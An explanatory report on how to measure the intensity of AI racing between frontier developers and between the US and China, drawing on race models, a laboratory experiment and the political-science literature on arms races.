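# Measuring how hard AI developers and states are racing

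## What racing is and what a measure of it must show

In an AI race, companies or governments compete to build or use advanced artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The term usually refers to two overlapping contests, one between companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in China, and another between the American and Chinese governments. The companies compete over frontier models, general-purpose AI systems that perform at or near the best level available at the time. A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds such models.

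Many researchers blame the race for weak safety work. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe the usual mechanism. One company cuts its safety testing to get to market sooner, which worsens its competitors' prospects and puts pressure on them to cut theirs. They all end up in roughly the positions they started from, but doing less safety work than they would have liked. Governments also cite the race, mostly as a reason to hurry. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote a White House plan whose primary goal is "dominance in this global race". In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needs to slow down. Any of them could in theory have slowed down alone, but Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that the industry's proposals depend on the companies acting together.

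All of this assumes that the competitors are racing hard. Checking that assumption first requires a definition of racing.

### Race intensity

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines a technological race as a contest to develop something new in which whoever finishes first gets the biggest reward. This definition identifies when companies have a reason to race, but not how hard they race. Race intensity is more useful for measurement. It is how strongly each competitor's speed and risk-taking depend on what its rivals do, or on what it expects them to do.

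Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each release a new frontier model every three months. A release is when people outside the company can start using the model. Suppose also that each learns the other will take five months over its next model. Alder would take five months as well and spend the extra time on testing. Birch would change nothing, because it releases a model whenever a new batch of chips comes into service, and it would keep doing so even if Alder closed down. So only Alder is racing the other, even though both release models on the same schedule.

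Anthropic is in a position something like Alder's. It writes in *When AI builds itself* that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. By its own account, its speed depends partly on theirs. This is only a statement of intent, and it commits Anthropic to little, since the systems for verifying a slowdown do not exist yet. But Anthropic has also delayed training without waiting for a rival to go first. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay was mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. So a company can be racing in some decisions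 and not in others, which a yes-or-no measure of racing would miss.

The dependence may also be lopsided. A developer might speed up whenever a rival does but treat a rival's pause as a chance to pull ahead. Anthropic worries about this because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Seeing developers speed up together is therefore weak evidence that they would also slow down together.

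One objection to measuring race intensity is that no AI race exists. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI has no finish line and that leads are short-lived because knowledge leaks. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race. Both are good arguments against the metaphor, and the first is also a good argument against racing, but neither shows that nobody is racing. Askell and colleagues allow for a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead without ever reaching an end point, and Arbel and Tokson themselves warn that governments that believe in a race may create one. Race intensity depends on how competitors behave, whether or not there is a prize worth having.

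### Pace, numbers and closeness

Racing is easily confused with fast progress, but either can occur without the other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If every developer gets tools like these at about the same time, the tools are a common cause that speeds them all up, even if none is reacting to the others. In a chip shortage, developers could race hard and still make slow progress.

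The number of competitors is not a good measure of racing either. Two can be enough, as in the naval arms race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Drug companies compete intensely and gain a great deal by reaching the market early, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug very expensive for the company that sells it. They also note that in many markets the latecomer does better than the pioneer, because it can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. In those markets, adding competitors does not necessarily make companies hurry more.

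Closeness between rival models can make racing more intense, but it does not show whether competitors have responded to it. Askell and colleagues note that, in a perpetual race, the leader has less reason to trade safety for speed the further it is ahead of second place. In the essay that Lotz reports on, Amodei describes the American frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart", and Anthropic's six-week delay came while the field was this close.

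Models can also be close in capability for reasons other than effort. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. According to Arbel and Tokson, the release itself gave competitors the crucial information that the approach worked. Other developers train their models on the outputs of a rival's model. A follower can stay close this way without skipping any tests.

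Which country is ahead in AI depends on what is compared. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, finds the United States ahead on capability and capital and China ahead on cost and industrial capacity. Such a ranking is useful, but it doesn't measure how hard either country is racing, because a country can lead without pushing hard.

### Pressure, response and sacrifice

Racing has three parts, and an indicator (something observable that stands in for race intensity) usually catches only one or two of them.

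Pressure is what a competitor stands to lose by being slow. A company can lose customers, investors, or early access to scarce chips, data and researchers, and a government can lose its security. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, has warned that a pause for safety could leave the country "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

Response is what the competitor does about the pressure, such as releasing sooner or buying more chips. Sacrifice is what it gives up in the process. Testing is the most common example, and outsiders learn about it mainly from the system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards at release. States make sacrifices too. When the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the military to adopt AI quickly, he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Arbel and Tokson).

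A company under heavy pressure may accept a loss instead of responding. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. Another company may respond without sacrificing safety, by hiring more engineers or buying more chips while keeping all its existing tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition does not always reduce safety, and that anyone who claims it affects testing or release dates has to show this for the particular case.

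Competitors can push each other towards caution. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, but if it is right, those companies' conduct depends strongly on a rival and they take fewer risks as a result. A measure of race intensity therefore has to show whether rivals make a company more or less cautious, as well as how strongly they influence it.

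The usual candidates for indicators divide up as follows.

| Indicator | Part of racing it touches | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Release interval (time between one frontier release and the next) | Response | Developers bringing launches forward |
| Testing window (time between a tester's first access to a model and its release) | Sacrifice, some response | Tests that developers shorten to save time |
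| Safety share (part of staff, computing power or money that goes to safety) | Sacrifice | Resources moved from safety to speed |
| Security spending | Sacrifice or response | Protection that a developer skips in a hurry, or buys to keep rivals out |
| Investment in chips and data centres | Response | Attempts to outbuild rivals |
| Outside scorecards of safety practices | Sacrifice | Safeguards that are missing or that a developer has dropped |
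| Race language in speeches and policies | Pressure, sometimes sacrifice | What leaders fear losing, and what they say they would accept |
| Insider testimony and surveys | All three | Reasons behind decisions |

Nothing in the table directly records how a competitor's actions depend on its rivals. That would require knowing what the competitor would have done if its rivals had acted differently, which nobody can observe. Insider testimony comes closest, since someone who was in the meeting may know why a launch date changed. Experiments can deliberately vary a rival's behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players based their choices on their opponent's earlier actions, but they were not running AI companies.

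### Who is racing whom

Race intensity is a relation between competitors, so the smallest unit in which anyone can measure it is a pair, whereas a release interval can be measured for a single company. Each pair needs two measurements because dependence can differ by direction. Alder's dependence on Birch, for example, is high, while Birch's on Alder is zero. Five developers have twenty such one-way relations, and an industry average could hide intense racing between two of them while the other three act independently. When rivals move so close together that nobody can tell who is reacting to whom, the whole group is the best available unit.

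Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which requires that the countries' foreign and defence policies be heavily interdependent and that their rivalry, rather than domestic forces, drive the growth in arms. A country that is merely modernising its army is not in an arms race under this definition. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) asks whether today's competition in military AI is "genuinely reciprocal or just parallel modernization".

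Races between companies and races between states need separate measures because the competitors act differently. Companies release products, while states set budgets, loosen safety rules and order their armed forces to adopt AI. The stakes and the risks each side might accept also differ. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI system if the alternative were to fall behind a rival state. Regulation differs as well, since a government can impose the same rules on all the companies in its territory, but no regulator has authority over the governments.

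The two races also intensify each other, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice. American technology lobbyists have cited the race with China as a reason to block state-level AI laws. They may really fear China or may want to avoid regulation at home, and their argument is weak evidence of whether their employers are racing one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises about AI development, adds a mixed type of race in which states back their own companies. In these cases, it probably makes sense to classify the evidence by whether the company's management or the government sets the pace.

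### Four tests for an indicator

CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* says that there are so many statistics about AI, and so little agreement on which matter, that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". The four tests below make such selection harder, and each is illustrated with an indicator that fails it.

- Observability is whether an outsider can get the data, for every competitor and at regular intervals. The share of experiments that AI agents design inside each company would be very informative, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists it among the figures that companies keep to themselves.
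- Reliability is whether two people who measure the same thing get the same number. The share of Anthropic's code that its own AI writes is above 80% if one counts lines merged into the company's codebase, and 90% or more, by its leaders' estimate, if one includes scripts and experimental code.
- Direction is whether more racing pushes the indicator up, down or either way. A developer in a hurry may neglect security, or may spend more on it to stop rivals from copying its models, so a rise in security spending could mean more racing or less.
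- Specificity is whether the indicator moves because of racing and not because of something else. During development of the V-22, an American military aircraft, schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, and Scharre quotes its manager blaming a funding deadline.

The V-22 aircraft illustrates a limit of using testing time as evidence of an AI race. A count of its skipped tests would have revealed a clear sacrifice of safety. Skipping them probably led to deaths, since the effect they would have examined later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the count alone could not have shown whether the tests were skipped because of a rival or a budget.

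Few indicators do well on all four tests. Release dates are public, and people can agree on them once they settle which launches count, but a short gap between releases has many possible causes. An employee who heard why the company moved up a launch can report the cause directly, but such accounts appear irregularly, cover only some companies, and usually come from people who favor a particular conclusion about racing.

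## What models and experiments predict about racing developers

Anyone looking for racing in these indicators needs to know which patterns it would produce. Economists have modelled races to invent something since the 1970s, and a smaller literature applies the idea to AI. The models' predictions differ widely, especially on what a competitor does once it falls behind.

### Safety and the size of the lead

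*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

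Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader, and the difference has to be bigger than the lead. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower can do one of two things:

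- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can undercut the leader by lowering its own safety level to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, succeeds with roughly that probability and values success at 1, so this option is worth about *s* − Δ.

The follower gains nothing by undercutting the leader's safety level *s* if *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader prefers more safety as long as it still wins, so it picks the highest level that gives the follower no reason to undercut it. That level is Δ/*e*, the lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

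With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. The follower gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 if it undercuts, so it has no reason to undercut. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the safety level drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with the same cap.

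In this model, a lead of 1 is the head start a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If that would save a developer ten months, a lead of 0.3 is three months. Nobody knows how much time any real developer would save this way, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

Adding teams raises the risk of disaster when capabilities are public, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, the paper's formula for total risk gives a 42% chance of disaster with two teams and 67% with five.

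The link between the gap and safety also depends on what the teams know about their capabilities. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, whatever the actual gap is. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions. So if a developer's testing stays the same while a rival catches up, the developer may not be racing, or it may not realise how close the rival is.

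### More rivals and closer rivals

Most economic models of research races leave out safety and predict only how hard firms work. Their predictions differ on whether more rivals make a firm work harder.

Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, assumed that each firm makes one investment at the start, which sets its chance of making the discovery at any moment. The first firm to succeed takes the whole reward. With more rivals, each firm invests less because it is less likely to win, yet the discovery comes sooner because more firms are looking for it. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, assumed instead that all firms spend money continuously until one of them wins. In this version, each firm spends more when it has more rivals.

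AI developers have both kinds of cost. They commit money to data centres years ahead and pay researchers by the month, so it would be hard to say from theory alone whether a new competitor should raise or lower an existing developer's spending. Total spending may also stay flat while the share spent on safety falls. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and two co-authors, holds the industry's total resources fixed. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting the industry among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

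No firm can be ahead in Loury's model or in Lee and Wilde's, because past research doesn't affect a firm's current chance of making the discovery. A head start matters only when knowledge accumulates. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) gives conditions under which even a tiny head start makes the other firm quit at once. Under these conditions, two firms would lose money if both stayed in until the discovery, and the follower cannot overtake the leader. The leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. The follower foresees that it would have to quit then, so it quits now.

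The follower stays in the race if it has some hope of overtaking the leader, perhaps through a breakthrough or because the leader learns of its progress late. In that case, the two firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and the follower drops out only after falling far behind.

Several later models give similar results. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When they added uncertainty about the technology in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader worked harder than the follower, and effort rose as the gap shrank. Grossman and Shapiro likewise found in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) that both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

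In practice, firms that fall behind often try harder to catch up, and *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) models this behavior. A firm's accumulated knowledge keeps improving its chances of winning even if it reduces its effort, so the leader can ease off and the follower eventually works harder. In the model, total effort is not always highest when the two firms are level.

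Doraszelski's examples include the race to sequence the human genome. After the company Celera challenged the Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sped up its work. Outsiders can hardly hope for clearer evidence of a reaction to a rival, since the project had published a target date before the challenge and changed it afterwards.

Laboratory results are mixed too. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired up players who chose no, low or high research effort in each round. Tied players put in the most effort and followers the least, with leaders in between. But Kassab and Xie also report that an earlier experiment (Zizzo, 2002) gave only limited support to Harris and Vickers's 1987 model. In that experiment, leaders did not invest more than followers, and investment did not change with the gap between them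 as predicted.

Reasonable evidence supports the idea that competitors work harder when they are close, but how laggards behave is an open question. A developer that falls behind and slows down may have done so because of its rivals, so someone measuring racing can't infer from the slowdown alone that the developer is indifferent to them.

### What rivals can see of each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government making them. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than full speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Firms that stay level with safety research are "pacing".

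The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium (neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone) and constant racing is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader facing a rival that will race regardless earns about 1.5% more by racing than by slowing down until the rival catches up. If the rival would instead start pacing once it caught up, both firms would do better by pacing. Two industries with the same technology, profits and risks could therefore behave quite differently, so knowing the pressure on developers is not enough to predict their response.

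A lagging firm's speed is weak evidence of whether developers are racing or pacing, because a firm that is behind develops at full speed in both equilibria. Only the leader behaves differently, because under pacing it may wait for its rival.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the model. If safety research moves at half of full speed and deployment comes six months after development, a firm that breaks away from pacing gains three months' worth of full-speed development before its rival notices. Pacing fails at low risk whatever the delay, survives at intermediate risk only if the delay is short enough, and can survive any delay at high risk. The time between a developer finishing a model and releasing it is therefore worth tracking, because a long delay makes restraint harder to sustain and rivals may react only when they find out.

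This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. The difference is that their teams choose a safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep watching and respond, which is probably closer to how AI companies operate now. But Fudenberg and Koh's firms cannot spend anything on safety, so their model doesn't predict the safety share.

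### An AI race with human players

Experiments are useful because people may not behave as equilibrium models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, paired them and asked each to play a company in a technology race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants.

In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2. Unsafe also paid slightly more in each round whatever the opponent did. But a winner who had used it might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

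The researchers registered two hypotheses in advance, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict these choices, but it did not. They added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

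The results relevant to racing come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers planned after seeing the data and which is more likely to turn up chance patterns. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. When another analysis allowed each pair its own baseline level of risk-taking, the estimate fell by more than half and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, possibly because some pairs consisted of two risk-takers.

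The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one model, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round where both had played Safe, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.048). It was no longer significant when the model left out each player's first choice, and in a simpler model the estimate had the opposite sign.

A two-player game for a few pounds can show that people sometimes match a stranger's risk-taking even without pressure from investors or national rivalry. It cannot show how much competition increases risk-taking, because every player had a rival and only the level of risk varied. Its numbers also can't be applied to AI companies, which have several rivals, answer to boards and regulators, have reputations to protect, and see one another's decisions late or not at all. An AI disaster could harm everyone, but the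 setback in the game hurt only the winner, so a player who was losing had little to fear from another Unsafe move.

That last feature may help explain why followers put in the least effort in Kassab and Xie's experiment but perhaps took more risks in this one. Effort cost Kassab and Xie's players money, while Unsafe moves in this experiment cost a losing player almost nothing. A real developer that falls behind might cut both its research budget and its safety tests, so speed and risk-taking need to be recorded separately.

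### The signatures of racing

The most direct sign of racing is a developer changing a launch date, a budget or a test plan in response to a rival, as the Human Genome Project did. The reaction coefficient measures how much one competitor's effort changes when a rival's effort changes by one unit. Lewis Fry Richardson used this idea in his equations for arms races. If Birch adds ten engineers and Alder adds four in response, Alder's coefficient is 0.4. A developer that ignores its rivals has a coefficient of zero. Loury's model implies a negative coefficient, since each firm cuts back a little when a rival invests more.

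A racing developer should also change its speed as the gap with its rivals narrows or widens, most likely speeding up when they are nearly level. Because the models disagree about how laggards behave, an observer should track leaders and followers separately and count a change in either direction as evidence of racing. A developer that keeps the same pace while its lead grows and shrinks is probably not racing, unless it has misjudged the lead.

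The most distinctive sign of racing is that developers put less effort into safety as the gap between them narrows. A change that affects all developers, such as cheaper chips, could narrow the gap but would not obviously reduce safety work. Even so, safety effort could fall for reasons other than racing, such as better tools that make the same tests quicker. Safety can also fall while the gap stays the same, if developers come to fear a rival's victory more. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, with the lead fixed at 0.3, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the leader's safety level from 0.6 to 0.4.

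## How scholars of war measured arms races

Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began describing the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Researchers have since spent decades searching military budgets for the kind of arms race his equations describe and arguing about whether such races lead to war. They had far more data than anyone has on AI developers, including yearly budgets going back to 1816, but they still disagreed about which countries had been racing.

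### Richardson's equations

The model follows two hostile countries with arms levels *x* and *y*. An arms level can be military spending, a number of warships or anything else that both sides are building up. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations as:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand side is how fast a country's arms level is changing. For the first country, it depends on three things:

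- Reaction (*ky*): the more arms the rival has, the faster the country adds its own.
- Fatigue (−*ax*): the more arms the country already has, the more the expense holds it back.
- Grievance (*g*): a constant push to arm, whatever the rival has. It is negative if the country is content with how things are.

If the rival's level stopped changing, the first country would eventually settle at *x* = (*k*/*a*)*y* + *g*/*a*, so *k*/*a* is its long-run reaction coefficient. With *k* = 0.9 and *a* = 1, the first country eventually adds 0.9 units for every unit the rival adds.

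The two countries' arms levels stabilize if fatigue outweighs reaction, meaning that *ab* is greater than *kl*. If *kl* is greater and both countries have grievances, their arms grow without limit.

Suppose both countries have a fatigue of 1 and a grievance of 10, and start out spending 50 a year. With a reaction of 0.9, the rival's arms push spending up by 45, fatigue pulls it down by 50 and grievance adds 10, so spending at first rises by 5 a year. The increases then get smaller, and each country's spending reaches about 82 after ten years and levels off at 100, where the three terms cancel out (90 − 100 + 10 = 0).

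With a reaction of 1.1, spending rises by 15 a year at first (55 − 50 + 10) and then faster. Each country spends about 308 after ten years and 1,008 after twenty.

The level and growth of spending don't show how strongly the countries react to each other. Two countries that ignored each other would also settle at 100 if each had a grievance of 100 and a fatigue of 1. In the runaway case, growth slows towards 10% a year, but two countries could also grow at that rate for purely domestic reasons.

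Smith also notes that three countries can be unstable together even if each pair is stable. For example, three countries might each have a fatigue of 1 and a reaction of 0.6 to each of the others. Any two alone would reach stable arms levels, since 0.6 × 0.6 is less than 1. But with all three, each country's reactions to its two rivals add up to 1.2, which is more than its fatigue, so all three keep building up arms without limit. Measuring AI developers only in pairs could miss a race like this.

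### How well the equations fit real budgets

Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two alliances that later fought the First World War. Their spending grew exponentially between 1908 and 1914, which he took as support for the model. But Smith points out that pressures inside each country, or a third country to which both sides were responding, could also produce exponential growth. Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he didn't treat them as a law of nature.

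Later researchers estimated the equations directly, by checking whether one country's spending depends on its rival's. They had to make many choices that the model does not specify, such as whether to use total spending or its share of the economy, which exchange rate to use and how much time to allow for a reaction. The results are sensitive to these choices. Smith warns that researchers can keep trying combinations until one confirms what they already believed.

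According to Smith, most surveys of this work find only limited evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan provide some of the better evidence. Their military spending showed signs of a stable action-reaction pattern from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down after that, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, used data on 136 countries from 1988 to 2003 to test whether countries react to each other's military spending. After allowing for income, population, war, democracy and other factors, they found that spending by a country's rivals had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on the share of its economy that it spent on its military. When they left out most members of the Cold War alliances, they found a clear positive effect from spending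 by the wider group of countries that affect a country's security, mostly its neighbours. One explanation they consider is that governments try to keep up with their neighbours' latest equipment whether or not they feel threatened.

Some countries may still react to their rivals despite these results. The estimates assume that all countries react equally strongly, and an average can hide a few intense races.

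### Do arms races lead to war?

Other researchers put the equations aside and asked whether disputes become wars more often when the countries involved have been racing. To answer this, they needed a rule for deciding which pairs of countries were racing. Much of this work uses data from the Correlates of War project, which compiles records of wars, disputes and military strength since 1816. Its data on national capabilities include each state's military spending and number of military personnel.

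Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes. He smoothed each side's rate of military growth before the dispute and multiplied the two rates, so that the result would be high only if both sides had been building up quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 became wars (82%), compared with 3 of the other 71 (4%).

If those figures were right, an arms race would be an excellent warning of war, but Wallace did not publish the underlying scores, and other researchers could not reproduce them. Critics also argued that the index could count a one-sided build-up as a race. Multiplying growth rates can have this effect. If one country's rate is 20% a year and the other's is 2%, the product is 40, which is higher than the 36 for two countries with rates of 6%.

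Much of the support for Wallace's conclusion also came from the two world wars, which he split into separate pairs of countries. He even included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, years into the Second World War. Splitting the wars made a few very large events look like many independent confirmations.

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, a reply to Wallace's paper of the same name, Diehl (1983) tried to replicate Wallace's finding with disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Diehl recoded the races and found that 3 of the 13 disputes that followed one became wars (23%), compared with 9 of the other 73 (12%). The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, but with so few races, this is weak evidence against a link. If racing had made no difference, about 1.8 of the 13 disputes would have become wars, roughly one fewer than the actual number.

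Michael Horn (1987) added a test for acceleration. To count as an arms race, military spending had to grow faster before the dispute than it did on average from 1816 to 1980, and faster in the second half of the build-up than in the first. More than half of the races ended in war when Horn looked at the twelve years before a dispute, but he found no significant relationship between races and war when he looked at only six. Horn thought a long build-up reflects a lasting conflict, while a short one may reflect a passing quarrel.

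A textbook arms race can fail Horn's acceleration test. In the runaway example above, spending grows by 30% a year at the start but by only about 13% a year after ten years, because the fixed grievance matters less as budgets get bigger. The example fails the test because its growth rate is falling, even though the yearly increases are getting larger in money terms.

Susan Sample (1997) applied both Diehl's and Horn's measures to several sets of disputes and found a positive, significant relationship between racing and war in every combination, even without the controversial pairs from the world wars. In one test, she used Diehl's measure on a larger set of 257 disputes involving major powers. Of the 53 that followed a race, 14 became wars (26%), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8%). The 26% was close to Diehl's 23%, but the larger sample made it much easier to tell the gap between disputes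 with and without a race from chance.

In a study of Greece and Turkey, Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou report that Sample's work on major powers found the link only before 1945. A measure that works well in one technological era may therefore stop working in the next.

All of these studies started with disputes, so they couldn't detect an arms race that had prevented a dispute. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) instead identified arms races first and then checked what followed. It covered strategic rivals, pairs of states whose leaders see each other as enemies, from 1816 to 1993, and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

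*Mutual Military Build-Ups and War*, a dataset by the political scientist Steven Miller, defines a mutual build-up as one in which both rivals increase their military spending or personnel by at least 8% a year for at least three years. There must also be historical evidence that the build-ups weren't a coincidence or the result of other priorities.

Miller rebuilt the data using newer records. In his version, 20 of the 95 confrontations that followed a mutual build-up became wars with at least 1,000 deaths (21%), compared with 180 of the other 2,229 (8%). Since 180 of the 200 wars followed no such build-up, the absence of an arms race is not very reassuring.

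Diehl, Sample and Miller found that 21–26% of disputes or confrontations became wars when they followed an arms race, compared with 8–12% otherwise. These results aren't independent, because the studies cover overlapping history and sometimes use the same measure. Even so, Wallace's 82% looks like a product of the coding, while a more modest link between arms races and war seems fairly robust.

It is less clear whether the races cause the wars. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), Crescenzi and Diehl called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if, for example, a bitter territorial dispute caused both the arming and the war. Gibler and colleagues tried to address this by modelling the start of disputes separately from their escalation, and still found races associated with both.

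Benmelech and Monteiro find that higher military spending reduces conflict between pairs of states, although they describe the gains in deterrence as modest. This may be consistent with Gibler and colleagues' findings, because high spending is different from two rivals building up at the same time. The results may depend on whether researchers measure how much countries spend or how fast their spending grows.

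### Lessons for coding a race

Researchers should identify the rivals in a race before looking at their growth. If they pick two AI developers because their spending rose together, they can't then use that spending as evidence that the two are rivals. It would be better to list the competitors that each developer named in company documents written before the period being studied.

Some political scientists define rivals as states that have repeated military disputes, a definition others can easily check. But, as Nioutsikos and colleagues note, researchers can't then use rivalry to explain why disputes start. Other political scientists judge whether leaders saw each other as enemies, which avoids the circularity but is harder to replicate.

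Researchers also have to fix the threshold for a race, and the number of years it covers, in advance. Horn's results show how much the choice of years can matter. The 8% threshold was high for military budgets, but in an industry where every company's spending grows by 50% a year, every pair of companies would count as racing. If the figures aren't adjusted for inflation, rising prices alone could push a country over the threshold.

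Nioutsikos and colleagues instead compare growth with a baseline. They divide the history of Greece and Turkey into periods of stronger and weaker rivalry, and calculate each country's average growth in each period. They count a mutual build-up when both countries exceed their own averages. The same approach could help with AI companies, but the baseline would have to come from a period or group of companies with less racing, because a company's own average would already be high if racing were intense throughout the period.

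Even a written threshold leaves room for judgement. One group of researchers found a mutual build-up between Greece and Turkey in 1975–78, while another found none in the countries' entire history. Miller removed some of the races that Gibler and colleagues had counted, including one between China and Japan in 1940–44, when the two were already at war, and one between Ethiopia and Somalia in the 1970s, where the data showed only one year of build-up by Somalia. Two people should therefore code the same cases separately and publish their disagreements.

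Domestic pressures can also produce fast growth on both sides, so researchers have to test for them separately. Smith quotes a critic who called the action-reaction account of weapons programmes "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". Nioutsikos and colleagues use budgets to find periods worth investigating and leave the motives to historical research.

A naval race between Greece and the Ottoman Empire shows why both are useful. After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottomans sought two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time. Greece responded by ordering its own, but these would arrive later, so Greek leaders seriously considered attacking first. That war never happened, because the First World War broke out and Britain seized the Ottoman ships. Budgets might show the purchases, but not that one order prompted the other or how close the two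 countries came to war.

Secret spending makes growth rates unreliable when the hidden share changes. If a country spends 100 openly each year while its secret spending rises from 20 to 40, its published budget doesn't grow but its real spending rises by 17%. It helps to keep two records, one of the best current estimate of what each side was spending and one of what its rivals believed at the time that it was spending.

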